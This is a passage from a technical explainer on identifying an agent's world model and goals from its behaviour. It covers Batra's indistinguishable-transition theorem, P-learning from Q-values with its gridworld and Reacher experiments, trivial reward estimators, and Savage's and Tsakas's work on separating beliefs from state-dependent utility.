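Write $P_{s,a}$ for the row of next-state probabilities after action $a$ in state $s$. Batra's main theorem is that $P$ and $\tilde P$ have the same optimal actions for every reward $r(s,a)$ if and only if there is an invertible matrix $L$, with rows that sum to 1, such that for every state and action

$$\tilde P_{s,a}=\Big(P_{s,a}+\frac{1}{\gamma}\,e_s^{\top}(L-I)\Big)L^{-1}$$

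Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $e_s^{\top}(L-I)$ is the row of $L-I$ that belongs to state $s$. Any such $L$ gives an indistinguishable world as long as none of the resulting probabilities is negative. The matrix for our two worlds is

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1.1&-0.1\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The calculation for *a* in state 0 starts with the first row of $L-I$, which is (0.1, −0.1). Dividing it by 0.8 gives (0.125, −0.125). Adding this to (0.30, 0.70) gives (0.425, 0.575), and multiplying by $L^{-1}$ gives (0.25, 0.75), as in the table.

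The matrix also converts any policy's values in the original world into its values in the second one. For "always *a*", the values 2.41 and 1.48 become 1.1 × 2.41 − 0.1 × 1.48 ≈ 2.50 and 0.2 × 2.41 + 0.8 × 1.48 ≈ 1.67.

To see why no choice ever differs, multiply the formula by $\gamma L$ and apply both sides to any list of values $v$. After rearranging, this gives

$$\gamma\,\tilde P_{s,a}Lv-(Lv)(s)=\gamma\,P_{s,a}v-v(s)$$

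If $v$ is a policy's value function in the original world, adding $r(s,a)$ to the right side gives the advantage of $a$ in that world, and adding it to the left side gives the advantage in the second world. Every action therefore has the same advantage over every policy in both worlds, so the same policies are optimal.

Mustafin, Olshevsky and colleagues (2024), in *MDP Geometry, Normalization and Reward Balancing Solvers*, write an advantage as the product of two vectors, one containing the action's reward and transition probabilities and the other containing the policy's values. For *b* in state 1, which has no reward, the product is 0.536 × 2.41 − 0.736 × 1.48 ≈ 0.20 in the original world and 0.64 × 2.50 − 0.84 × 1.67 ≈ 0.20 in the second. Like a change of units, $L$ alters both vectors but not their product. Mustafin and colleagues shift the values by changing the rewards, which is potential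 shaping, whereas Batra keeps the rewards and changes the transitions.

### Why there are no other indistinguishable worlds

The harder half of the theorem is that every indistinguishable pair has such a matrix. Batra's proof uses rewards that make all actions equally good. Pick any values $v$ and set

$$r_v(s,a)=v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

This reward offsets the value the agent expects from the next state, so every action in state $s$ has a Q-value of $v(s)$. For example, if states 0 and 1 of the original world are to have values 1 and 0, the rewards are 0.76 for *a* and 0.40 for *b* in state 0, and −0.32 for *a* and −0.536 for *b* in state 1.

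All actions must then tie in the other world too, since it has the same optimal actions. So every policy is optimal there, and all policies share a single set of values $w$. In our second world these are 1.1 and 0.2. They satisfy

$$w(s)-\gamma\,\tilde P_{s,a}w=v(s)-\gamma\,P_{s,a}v$$

for every state and action. If we fix one policy, these equations have exactly one solution, and it depends linearly on $v$, so we can write $w=Lv$. Every policy gives the same $w$, so the same $L$ works for all of them, and substituting $Lv$ for $w$ leads back to the formula. The values 1.1 and 0.2 are the first column of $L$, because we started from values of 1 and 0. The rows of $L$ sum to 1 because a constant reward is worth the same in every world.

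Batra proves that we don't need to see exact ties between optimal policies. Such ties are unusual, and an agent that breaks them in its own way wouldn't reveal them. If a policy is one of several optimal ones, adding a small reward bonus for each of its actions makes it the only optimal policy. The rewards with ties therefore lie on the boundaries between regions where different policies are uniquely optimal, so anyone who knows the regions also knows the boundaries.

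### What the optimal actions do reveal

We learn only which option is better from a single best action, but we can also learn how much better by varying the reward. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 0, whichever action it takes. We add a penalty for *b* in each state, and make the one in state 1 so large that the agent never takes *b* there. In state 0, the agent takes *b* if the penalty there is below 1/3 and *a* if it is above. If we instead make the penalty in state 0 very large and vary the one in state 1, the agent switches actions in state 1 at a penalty of 1/5.

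The second world has the same two switching points. Any world with these switching points has the same optimal actions as the original for every $r(s,a)$. So the agent's choices determine two numbers, but there are four unknown probabilities. The table shows how far each probability can vary without affecting any choice.

| State | Action | True chance of moving to state 0 | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
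| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | *a* | 0.30 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 0 | *b* | 0.75 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 1 | *a* | 0.40 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | *b* | 0.67 | 0.075 | 1 |

Choosing the two probabilities for *a* fixes the two for *b*. For example, if *a* never leads to state 0, then *b* must lead there 42% of the time from state 0 and 25% from state 1.

An agent in the original world could believe this and still choose optimally for every reward $r(s,a)$, although it would be surprised whenever *a* led to state 0, which happens 30% to 40% of the time. So choosing optimally for all these rewards doesn't guarantee that the agent's world model is accurate.

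The family of indistinguishable worlds has more dimensions when there are more states. For $n$ states, $L$ has $n^2$ entries, and requiring each row to sum to 1 leaves $n(n-1)$ of them free. If all transition probabilities are positive, small changes to $L$ keep them positive, and different matrices give different worlds, so the family has $n(n-1)$ dimensions near the original world. With $m$ actions in each state, the space of all transition functions has $mn(n-1)$ dimensions, which is $m$ times as many.

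For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 90 of 360 dimensions. The share falls with more actions because each one adds another 90 unknown probabilities but no new freedom in $L$. Batra warns that this share compares dimensions and doesn't mean that the observer is missing $1/m$ of the information.

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the best actions for infinitely many rewards. Batra leaves open how many well-chosen rewards would narrow the possibilities this far, and how much the observer could learn from approximately optimal agents.

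### Rewards for the next state

If the reward can also depend on the next state, the observer can usually recover the transition function completely. Suppose the agent gets $1-x$ if it takes *a* in state 0 and stays there, and pays $x$ if it takes *a* and leaves. All other rewards are zero. If $p$ is the chance of staying, the average reward for *a* is

$$p(1-x)-(1-p)x=p-x$$

so the agent takes *a* in state 0 if $p$ is above $x$ and avoids it if $p$ is below. With $x$ = 0.27, it takes *a* in the original world, where $p$ is 0.30, but *b* in the second, where $p$ is 0.25. Trying other values of $x$ narrows down $p$ by repeated halving, as with the betting goals in the previous section.

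No single reward $r(s,a)$ could replace this bet in both worlds, because the average reward for *a* is +0.03 in the original world and −0.02 in the second. A reward of this form doesn't depend on what happens after the action, so the agent can't use it to bet on the outcome.

Batra proves that the optimal actions under rewards $r(s,a,s')$ determine the transition probabilities in every state with at least two actions. If a state has only one action, the observer has no alternative to compare it with, so its transition probabilities can remain undetermined, but only if a bonus for visiting that state would never change which actions are optimal in any state.

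In one of Batra's examples, state 0 has two actions, and both lead to state 0 half the time and state 1 half the time. State 1 has a single action. Whether that action leads to state 0 always or only half the time doesn't change which actions are optimal, because the agent's choices don't affect which state comes next. If at least one state has two actions, transition probabilities drawn at random from a continuous distribution almost surely avoid such cases.

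### Rewards for the state alone

We learn less about the world model from optimal actions when rewards depend only on the state, $r(s)$, than when they also depend on the action, $r(s,a)$. In both of our worlds, *b* is more likely than *a* to lead to state 0 from either state. An optimal agent always takes *b* if state 0 has the higher reward and always takes *a* if state 1 does. If the rewards are equal, every action is optimal. We can therefore learn which action is more likely to lead to state 0, but not how likely either action is to lead there. The optimal actions would be the same if the probabilities were 0.02 for *b* and 0.01 for *a* in both states.

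With rewards $r(s,a)$, we could rule this out by penalizing *b*. The agent would then stop taking *b* at a much smaller penalty, since *b* would hardly improve its chance of reaching state 0. If rewards depend only on the state, we can't penalize one action and not the other, so we can't measure how much the agent gains by taking *b*.

In larger worlds, an agent has to choose between different mixtures of next states, so an observer can learn more from its choices. Batra shows that, in general, two transition functions have the same optimal actions for every state reward exactly when each deterministic policy is optimal for the same set of state rewards under both. Ng and Russell's inequalities describe those sets, so an observer can check the condition policy by policy. Nobody has yet found a formula like the one with $L$ for the indistinguishable worlds.

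Optimal values reveal much more about the world than optimal actions do, even under state rewards. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that in a deterministic world, optimal values determine which states the agent can reach in one step from each state. Suppose one state gives a reward of 1 and all the others give zero. If the agent needs $k$ steps to reach the rewarded state from another state, the other state's value is $\gamma^k$ times the rewarded state's value. The states with $k=1$ are the ones that lead directly to the rewarded state. Repeating this with each state as the rewarded one gives all the possible transitions.

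### Two environments that reveal no more than one

The theorem also has a consequence for inferring goals. Batra doesn't discuss softmax agents, so the following derivation is my own.

Let $V$ be the values that a softmax agent uses in the original world, either the optimal values or the soft ones. Its probability of taking an action depends only on the difference between that action's Q-value and $V(s)$, which is $r(s,a)+\gamma P_{s,a}V-V(s)$. By the identity above, this difference is the same in the second world if the values there are $LV$. The values there are $LV$ because optimal values and soft values each solve an equation that involves only these differences, and the solution is unique. So for any reward $r(s,a)$, the agent follows the same softmax policy in both worlds.

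An observer who has watched the agent in the original world therefore learns nothing more about $r(s,a)$ by watching it in the second, even though three of the world model's four probabilities change, one of them by 0.13. With β = 5, the soft-Q agent takes *a* in state 0 with probability 0.976 and *b* in state 1 with probability 0.684 in both worlds. By contrast, in the section on changed environments, lowering a single probability from 0.67 to 0.45 was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

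The rank test of Rolland and colleagues detects the problem. Since $E-\gamma P=(E-\gamma\tilde P)L$, the two halves of their matrix have the same column space, so its rank is only $S$, while identification requires $2S-1$. For our two worlds, the rank is 2 instead of 3. The converse also holds for a softmax agent with a known β and discount factor. If the second environment adds no information, whatever the reward $r(s,a)$ is, then Batra's formula must relate the two transition functions.

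If the goals are rewards $r(s,a)$, no number of them is enough to identify the transition function of a world with 10 states and 4 actions, although the count in the first section suggested that twelve might be. For each reward, every transition function in the 90-dimensional family gives the same softmax policy.

### When an inferred reward transfers safely

A reward $r(s,a)$ inferred in the original world is safe to use in the second, because if $L$ connects two environments, shaping with $h$ in the first is the same as shaping with $Lh$ in the second. The reward we shaped with $h$ = (0, 5) led the planner to the wrong policy when *b*'s probability fell to 0.45. But in the second world here, this is the same as shaping with (−0.5, 4), so the reward still leads to the right policy.

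Economists found the same condition while studying when they can predict people's behaviour after a change in transitions. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write it as

$$(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_b)^{-1}=(I-\gamma\tilde P_a)(I-\gamma\tilde P_b)^{-1}$$

for every action $a$ and some fixed reference action $b$, where $P_a$ is the transition matrix for always taking $a$. They credit the result to two papers from 2014, one by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and one by Norets and Tang. Some algebra shows that this equation holds exactly when Batra's matrix $L$ exists.

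Few real changes will satisfy the condition. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) write that the data determine a unique prediction for "only a narrow set of counterfactuals", and they give methods for bounding the predictions for the others. The strictness of the condition helps someone who wants to learn more about a reward, since two environments chosen at random will almost never satisfy it.

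All of this applies only if the agent's reward doesn't depend on the next state. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 7 when it takes *a* in state 0 and stays, and loses 3 when it takes *a* and leaves. These amounts average to zero in the original world but to −0.5 in the second, so the agent would take *a* less often there. Comparing its behavior in the two worlds would reveal something about its goal.

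Even when we can predict the agent's behaviour in the second world, we may not know whether it is better off there. Under the true reward, moving from the original world to the second raises the optimal value of state 0 by 0.08 and of state 1 by 0.15. Shaping that reward with $h$ = (5, 0) gives a reward that fits the agent's behaviour in both worlds just as well, but under it the move lowers these values by 0.42 and 0.85.

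## Recovering the world model from an agent's value estimates

The two worlds compared in the previous section look the same to anyone who sees only an agent's best actions. An observer who can also read the agent's Q-values can tell them apart. With the usual reward, an optimal agent in the original two-state world has values of 2.84 in state 0 and 2.07 in state 1, and a Q-value of 1.90 for *a* in state 1. If $p$ is the chance that *a* leads from state 1 to state 0, then

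$$1.90 = 0.8\,\big[\,2.84\,p + 2.07\,(1-p)\,\big]$$

and so $p$ is 0.40. In the second world, the same calculation gives 0.50. The agent's choices can't reveal this, because the two worlds differ only in the overall level of the Q-values in each state.

Letcher and colleagues assume that the observer knows an agent's Q-values, policy and reward for each of several goals, and ask when these determine the transition function. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a neural network to output Q-values, so anyone with the network can read them.

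### Value equivalence

With more than two states, many world models can fit the Q-values for a single goal. In a deterministic maze where the agent is rewarded only for reaching one square, the optimal value of a square $d$ steps from the goal is $\gamma^d$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma = 0.8$, two squares that are both two steps from the goal have the same value, 0.64. An action's Q-value is therefore the same whether the action leads to the first square, the second, or one of the two at random.

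Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call such models value equivalent. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions of the state if, for each policy and each function $v$ in these sets, the expected reward plus γ times the expected $v$ of the next state is the same under both models.

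Adding policies or functions to the sets can only rule out models. With 10 states, 4 actions and 4 policies that together take every action in every state, the remaining models form a set of at most 400 − 40$k$ dimensions, where $k$ is the number of linearly independent functions. Ten such functions leave only the true model.

This ambiguity helps an agent that has to plan with limited memory, because the agent can choose the simplest of the equivalent models. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues prove in *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that if a model gives every policy its true value under the agent's reward, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. Several models can meet this condition, so an agent may need the details that distinguish them only if its reward changes. Grimm and colleagues also argue that MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned its own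 model of Go, chess and Atari games, in effect trains towards a model that meets the condition.

### One equation per goal

In the maze, a second goal can distinguish the two squares. If it lies one step from the first square and three steps from the second, their values under this goal are 0.80 and 0.51, so an action's Q-value for the goal shows which square the action leads to.

For the general case, Letcher and colleagues let the reward $r(s',g)$ depend on the next state and the goal $g$. Arriving in $s'$ is then worth

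$$M(s',g) = r(s',g) + \gamma V(s',g)$$

The observer can compute this, because $V(s',g)$ is the average of the Q-values in $s'$, weighted by the policy. An action's Q-value is the average of $M$ over the possible next states:

$$Q(s,a,g) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, M(s',g)$$

This is one linear equation for each goal. Let $M$ also stand for the matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each state, and the equations for one action in one state become

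$$M\,P(s,a) = Q(s,a)$$

where $P(s,a)$ lists the unknown probabilities and $Q(s,a)$ lists the action's Q-values for all the goals.

Suppose an optimal agent in the two-state world has two goals. One pays 1 for each arrival in state 0, and the agent always takes *b*. The other pays 1 for each arrival in state 1, and it always takes *a*. For *b* in state 1, the equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3.93 & 2.86\\ 2.59 & 3.52\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}P(0\mid 1,b)\\ P(1\mid 1,b)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3.58\\ 2.90\end{pmatrix}$$

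and the solution is 0.67 and 0.33, the true probabilities.

The solution is unique if the rank of $M$, its number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of states. A goal whose row is a linear combination of the others adds no new constraint. If the rank is lower, there may be a way to move probability between next states without changing any of the Q-values.

### P-learning

Solving these equations directly is impractical if there are very many states. Letcher and colleagues introduce an algorithm called P-learning, which reverses Q-learning. Q-learning adjusts Q-values until they are consistent with experience of the world, whereas P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a world model until it is consistent with them. Each round has four steps:

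1. Pick a goal, a state and an action.
2. Draw two next states from the current model, and an action of the agent's policy in each.
3. For each draw, compute the error $r(s',g)+\gamma Q(s',a',g)-Q(s,a,g)$.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the product of the two errors, on average.

With a single draw, the algorithm would penalise a model for randomness as well as for being wrong, because individual draws differ from the Q-value even when their average equals it. Two independent draws avoid this. In ordinary Q-learning, a second draw would require returning the real environment to the same state, but here both draws come from the model and take almost no computation.

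If the model is a table of probabilities, the average update is

$$P_{n+1}(s,a) = P_n(s,a) - \alpha M^{\top}\big(M P_n(s,a) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

where α is the step size. By Theorem 1, if α is small enough, the table settles at the initial guess plus a correction for the Q-values that the guess gets wrong:

$$P_\infty(s,a) = P_0(s,a) + M^{+}\big(Q(s,a) - M P_0(s,a)\big)$$

Here $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $M$, which equals the ordinary inverse when $M$ has one, and $P_0$ is the initial guess. If the rank of $M$ equals the number of states, $M^{+}M$ is the identity matrix, so the initial guess cancels out. Otherwise, the algorithm finds the solution closest to the initial guess.

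For example, suppose a door leads to one of three rooms, where the agent stays forever. The rooms give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 per step, so with γ = 0.8 their values are 0, 5 and 10. The door in fact always leads to the middle room, and going through it has a Q-value of 5. If P-learning starts from a guess of 1/3 for each room, the guess also gives a Q-value of 5, so the error is zero and the guess never changes. If it starts from the guess that the door always leads to the first room, it converges to 1, 0.2 and 0.4. These numbers give the right Q-value but add up to 1.6, so they can't be probabilities. Letcher and colleagues suggest replacing the table's entries with the nearest valid probabilities after each update, or using a neural network that can only output valid ones.

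Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2022), in *World Value Functions*, had already solved such equations with one goal per state. In a four-room gridworld, they got some next states wrong because the agent's values weren't accurate everywhere, but restricting the equations to nearby squares gave usable results. A longer paper, also called *World Value Functions* (2022), used the recovered transitions to help the agent plan while it was learning. This planning did harm early in training, when the values were still wrong. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, tried to recover the dynamics from a single value function. According to Letcher and colleagues, that method works only in deterministic worlds and needs a condition on the values that rarely holds.

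### How many goals are enough

The number of goals depends on how many states an action can lead to. These are the results for finite worlds.

| What the observer knows about the world | Number of goals that is enough |
| --- | --- |
| Each action leads to exactly one state | 1 |
| Each action can lead to at most $N$ states, and the observer knows which | $N-1$ |
| Each action can lead to at most $N$ states, but the observer doesn't know which | $2N-1$ |
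| Nothing | $S$, or $S-1$ if we use the fact that probabilities sum to one |

These numbers hold when the Q-values are exact and the rewards are generic, meaning they have no special coincidences. If we draw each state's reward at random from a continuous range, the rewards are generic with probability 1.

In a deterministic world, $Q(s,a)$ must equal one of the columns of $M$, so the observer only has to find the matching column. One goal is enough if no two states have the same number in that goal's row. The maze doesn't meet this condition because some of its squares are equidistant, but adding a little random noise to each square's reward breaks the ties.

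A single goal does require very accurate Q-values. The method is certain to find the right next states if each Q-value is off by less than

$$\frac{\Delta}{2(1+\gamma A)}$$

where Δ is the smallest gap between two states' numbers and $A$ is the number of actions. If a world has 68 states whose numbers all lie between 0 and 1, some two of them are at most 0.015 apart. With four actions and γ = 0.99, the guarantee then needs errors below 0.0015. More goals make the columns longer and usually easier to tell apart.

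For a stochastic world, the last row of the table agrees with a simple count. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 360 unknown probabilities, and each goal supplies 40 Q-values, so nine goals supply exactly 360. But if the observer sees only optimal actions or a softmax policy, no number of rewards $r(s,a)$ is enough to recover the world model, as the previous section showed.

Making every state a goal, instead of choosing rewards at random, also determines the world model uniquely for almost every policy and for all but a finite number of discount factors. Letcher and colleagues give a three-state example in which the equations lack a unique solution only when the discount factor γ is exactly $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71.

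The third row has roughly twice as many goals as the second because two candidate models may assign probability to different states. Together they can involve 2$N$ states, and the observer has to rule out every way of moving probability among them.

If the Q-values for an action are off by at most ε in total across the goals, the recovered probabilities are off by at most

$$\|M^{+}\|_1\,(1+\gamma A)\,\varepsilon$$

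in total. In the two-state example above, this is about 2.8ε. The factor $\|M^{+}\|_1$ is large when the goals are nearly redundant, such as two neighbouring squares in a large maze.

In continuous worlds, the location of the goals usually matters more than their number. Suppose each goal gives a reward of 1 within a fixed distance of a target and 0 elsewhere. In a deterministic world where each episode ends on arrival, the Q-values determine the transitions if the targets cover the whole state space and a margin around it. If rewards instead fade smoothly with distance, a finite number of goals can be enough. Under strong smoothness assumptions, 2$d$ + 1 generic goals are enough for a state with $d$ dimensions if the agent follows the same policy for every goal. In a stochastic world, the targets must fill some region, which can be small, if rewards are smooth, and must again cover the space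 if rewards are all-or-nothing. Letcher and colleagues prove the stochastic results only for agents that follow one policy for all goals, and leave the general case open.

### Why more policies or discount factors don't replace goals

Collecting Q-values for many policies or discount factors, but only one goal, can fail to identify the world model, as the three rooms show. The agent can't do anything once it is in a room, so its policy there makes no difference. Changing the discount factor multiplies the value of all three rooms by the same number. A door that always leads to the middle room therefore has the same Q-value as one that leads to the first or third room with equal probability, whatever the policy and discount factor.

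Letcher and colleagues prove that for any number of states from four up, there are worlds like this in which no single reward on states identifies the transitions, even given the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor. Whatever the rewards in the three rooms, some shift of probability between the rooms leaves the expected reward unchanged. A second goal that gives reward only in the middle room would distinguish the two doors.

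### The gridworld experiments

Letcher and colleagues first tested the theory in FourRooms, a grid of four rooms with 68 open squares and four actions. They trained agents on different numbers of goals, with ten training runs for each number, and extracted a world model from the agents' Q-values. They then used that model to plan for two goals the agents had never trained on, both of which required reaching a target while avoiding squares that ended the episode without reward.

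| Version | Effect of an action | Training goals | Return of the new plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic | The agent moves as it chose | 1 | Optimal |
| Windy | The agent moves as it chose half the time, and turns 90 degrees left or right a quarter of the time each | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room, and other moves are deterministic | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

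Two of these results needed extra steps. In the deterministic version, Letcher and colleagues added noise to the reward to break ties, as recommended in the theory. In the windy version, they built into the algorithm the fact that the agent could only stay where it was or move to one of the four neighbouring squares. That left five possible next states, for which the theory requires four goals.

The teleporting experiment needed fewer goals than the theory predicts. A teleporting square can lead to 16 others, and the theory predicts that an observer who doesn't know which 16 needs 31 goals. Twenty may have been enough because most squares don't teleport, and because the solver allowed only valid probabilities, which rules out many solutions of the equations.

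### Planning for new kinds of goal

Reacher is a simulated arm with two joints. Its state consists of the joints' angular velocities and their angles, which determine the position of the fingertip. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to bring the fingertip to four points, one in each compass direction, and used P-learning to extract a model. Four all-or-nothing goals are far too few for the theorems to apply.

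The Q-values were poor, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. This is likely because P-learning depends on how consistent the Q-values are from one step to the next. Training reduces the inconsistency at each step, but the remainder can accumulate over many steps. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, an inconsistency of 0.01 per step can add up to an error of 1 in a Q-value.

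The small model error may also owe something to the network, which predicts the change in the state and starts out predicting almost no change. This is a fair first guess if the arm moves little in one step. Planning is a harder test, and Letcher and colleagues used the model to plan for three new goals:

- bring the fingertip to a point twice as far from the centre as any training goal
- reach a particular pair of joint angles
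- reach an angular velocity of 2 in both joints

The plans were close to optimal for all three. The result for the velocity goal is the most surprising, since the agents had trained only on positions and P-learning had sampled only velocities between −1 and 1. But the arm's future position depends on its current velocity, so Q-values for positions also contain information about velocities.

The result was similar in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The model extracted from an agent trained on four positions had an error of 0.0067, which was accurate enough to plan for new goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit that the fastest route breaks. A second agent was trained on four velocities, and the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true model.

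This shows that agents with different goals can have Q-values that imply nearly the same world model. It also means that the two models share most of their errors. Letcher and colleagues used the same kind of network and the same procedure for both, so the extraction method may have caused some of those errors, which makes the similarity weaker evidence about the agents.

### Better agents and better models

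Letcher and colleagues also trained Reacher agents with 42 network sizes, ten agents per size. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so the sizes that performed better almost always had more accurate models. An agent's return on the training goals had a correlation of 0.95 with the return of plans made in its extracted model for unseen goals.

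These results come from one environment and one set of goals, and only the network size varied. They don't show that the agents use a world model when they act, since an agent can compare Q-values without predicting the next state.

A unique solution isn't evidence that the agent has a world model. Letcher and colleagues prove that with as many goals as states, almost any table of Q-values determines exactly one solution. Even random Q-values from an untrained network would give one, though some of its "probabilities" might be negative. If the Q-values are nearly exact, the solution is close to the true world. Otherwise, it is just the model that would make the Q-values consistent, and we need another reason to think the agent believes it.

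With more goals than states, there are more equations than unknowns, so Q-values that don't come from a single world model will usually leave some equations unsatisfied. An agent that is consistently wrong, such as one that missed a change in its world, would still pass this check.

### Agents without Q-values

All the experiments used small environments in which the agent could see the full state. P-learning took less than ten seconds per run, but nobody has tested it on very large finite worlds. The theory doesn't cover agents that see only part of their world. P-learning also requires Q-values, which many agents don't learn.

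Proximal Policy Optimization, a popular algorithm, trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates the value of each state but not of each action. State values under a single policy can at best reveal where the agent's usual mixture of actions leads, not the effect of each action.

Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied such a critic in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the agent sees only part of the map. Since they couldn't use Q-values, they edited the game state and watched how the critic's estimate changed. One test used the rule that a player can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of the states they tested, the critic valued the version with both a diamond and a pickaxe above the versions that lacked one or both. They left out states where the agent could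 have made a pickaxe on the spot.

So the critic has learned more than that diamonds are good. But this method can only test rules the researcher already has in mind, and it doesn't give transition probabilities.

This method is even harder to apply to large language models, including those behind chatbots and coding agents, because they output a probability for each possible next piece of text, not an estimate of the reward that would follow. Some developers use a critic during training, but it usually estimates only state values, and users of the finished model can't access it. An observer could still offer a language model bets like those used to recover a world model from choices alone, if the model were competent enough at them.

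## When both the agent's beliefs and its goal are unknown

We couldn't tell what the man with the umbrella in the first section wanted without knowing which forecast he had heard. The methods since then have avoided this problem by taking one of the two unknowns as given: the agent's world model in inverse reinforcement learning, and its goal when we use betting goals to recover a subjective world model. If we know neither, one policy can leave the agent's beliefs completely undetermined.

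### A reward that fits every world model

Suppose a softmax agent with β = 1 takes *a* with probability 0.8 in state 0 and 0.3 in state 1. We can explain this policy by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability.

| State | Action | Probability | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | *a* | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| 0 | *b* | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| 1 | *a* | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| 1 | *b* | 0.7 | −0.36 |

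For a general β, the reward is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s)$. To see that it works, guess that every state has a soft value of zero. The future is then worth zero wherever an action leads, so each action's soft Q-value is just its reward. The smoothed maximum of these Q-values is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)\big)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log 1=0$$

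This agrees with the guess, which must be right because the soft values are unique. Applying the softmax formula to the Q-values gives back π. The proof never uses the transition function, so the reward fits the policy under every world model. The proof works for any policy that takes every action with positive probability.

The values are zero because the agent's rewards exactly cancel its entropy bonus. In state 0, the reward averages −0.50 per visit and the bonus is 0.50. In state 1, they are −0.61 and 0.61. Since all states have the same value, the agent would act the same way whatever it believed about where its actions lead.

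Rawat and Rust call this reward the "trivial estimator" because anyone can compute it from the policy alone. Other kinds of agent have trivial rewards too. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, we subtract a constant in each state so that the most likely action has a reward of 0. For an optimal agent, we can give the observed actions a reward of 0 and all other actions a reward of −1.

Watching the agent pursue more goals doesn't help if we don't know those goals either, because each new policy has its own trivial reward.

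Agents with opposite goals can behave identically, even when those goals are ordinary ones. The ambiguity therefore doesn't depend on the trivial reward, which may seem contrived because it describes an agent that simply likes doing what it does. Suppose an optimal agent always takes *b* in the two-state world. It may want to be in state 0 and correctly believe that *b* is more likely to lead there, or it may want to be in state 1 and mistakenly believe the same of that state.

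We can learn something about beliefs by restricting the goal. If the reward depends only on the state, the softmax agent must prefer *a* in state 0 and *b* in state 1 because of where it thinks the actions lead. The log odds of *a* over *b* are 1.39 in state 0 and −0.85 in state 1. The agent must therefore believe that *a* raises the chance of reaching the state it wants when taken in state 0 and lowers that chance when taken in state 1, with the first effect 1.6 times as large as the second. We still can't tell which state it wants, but we can rule out the true transition function as its belief, because under that function *a* lowers the chance of reaching state 0 from both states.

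### Savage's theorem

Decision theorists studied this problem long before inverse reinforcement learning existed. In 1954 Leonard Savage proved that a person whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility, with a unique probability for every event and a utility function that is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. So choices seem to reveal both beliefs and goals.

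In Savage's theory, a state is one way that the uncertain facts could turn out, such as rain or sun, and an act gives a consequence in each state. His main axioms make four demands:

- The person can rank all acts, and the ranking is consistent.
- If two acts have the same consequence in some state, that consequence doesn't affect which act the person prefers. (This is the sure-thing principle.)
- If the person prefers one consequence to another, they prefer it in every state that they consider possible.
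- Which of two events the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.

The remaining axioms are more technical. For example, one requires that the person can divide the possibilities finely enough that no single state matters much.

This is demanding because the person has to rank every conceivable act, including those with implausible outcomes, such as getting sunburnt in the rain. Many people also violate the sure-thing principle in choices described by Maurice Allais and Daniel Ellsberg.

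But even a person who satisfies every axiom may have beliefs that differ from the probabilities in Savage's theorem. The theorem gives unique probabilities only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows what happens without that assumption. If $\mu$ is the person's belief and $u_s$ their utility function in state $s$, we can replace the belief by any other $\tilde\mu$ that gives every state a positive probability, and compensate by rescaling the utilities:

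$$\tilde u_s=\frac{\mu(s)}{\tilde\mu(s)}\,u_s$$

Expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state, so we can change the probabilities and rescale the utilities to compensate without changing any act's expected utility. For example, suppose someone thinks that rain and sun are equally likely. If we change these probabilities to 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for sun, we must multiply the utilities by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 in the rain and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in the sun. A second person with these new probabilities and utilities thinks rain is four times as likely as sun, but makes exactly the same choices as the first person because the utility multiplier is a quarter as large in the rain as in the sun, so no bet can distinguish them.

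Tsakas's main example adapts one that Robert Aumann raised in letters to Savage. A man is paralysed, and we want to know how likely his wife thinks he is to recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovering. But she may value money more if he recovers and can enjoy it with her. If she values it twice as much in that case, her indifference implies that she thinks the chance is 82%. If she values it three times as much, it implies 75%.

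Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

### The debate over state-dependent utility

The third and fourth axioms require the person's preferences to be the same in every state, but Tsakas explains that the person's utilities can still differ between states. The wife prefers more money to less whether or not her husband recovers, so she can satisfy both axioms and still get more out of each dollar if he does.

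According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), we can test whether *some* state-independent utility function fits a person's choices, but we need other data to test whether it is the person's actual utility function. If the wife took risks with money only when her husband was healthy, for example, no state-independent utility function would fit her choices.

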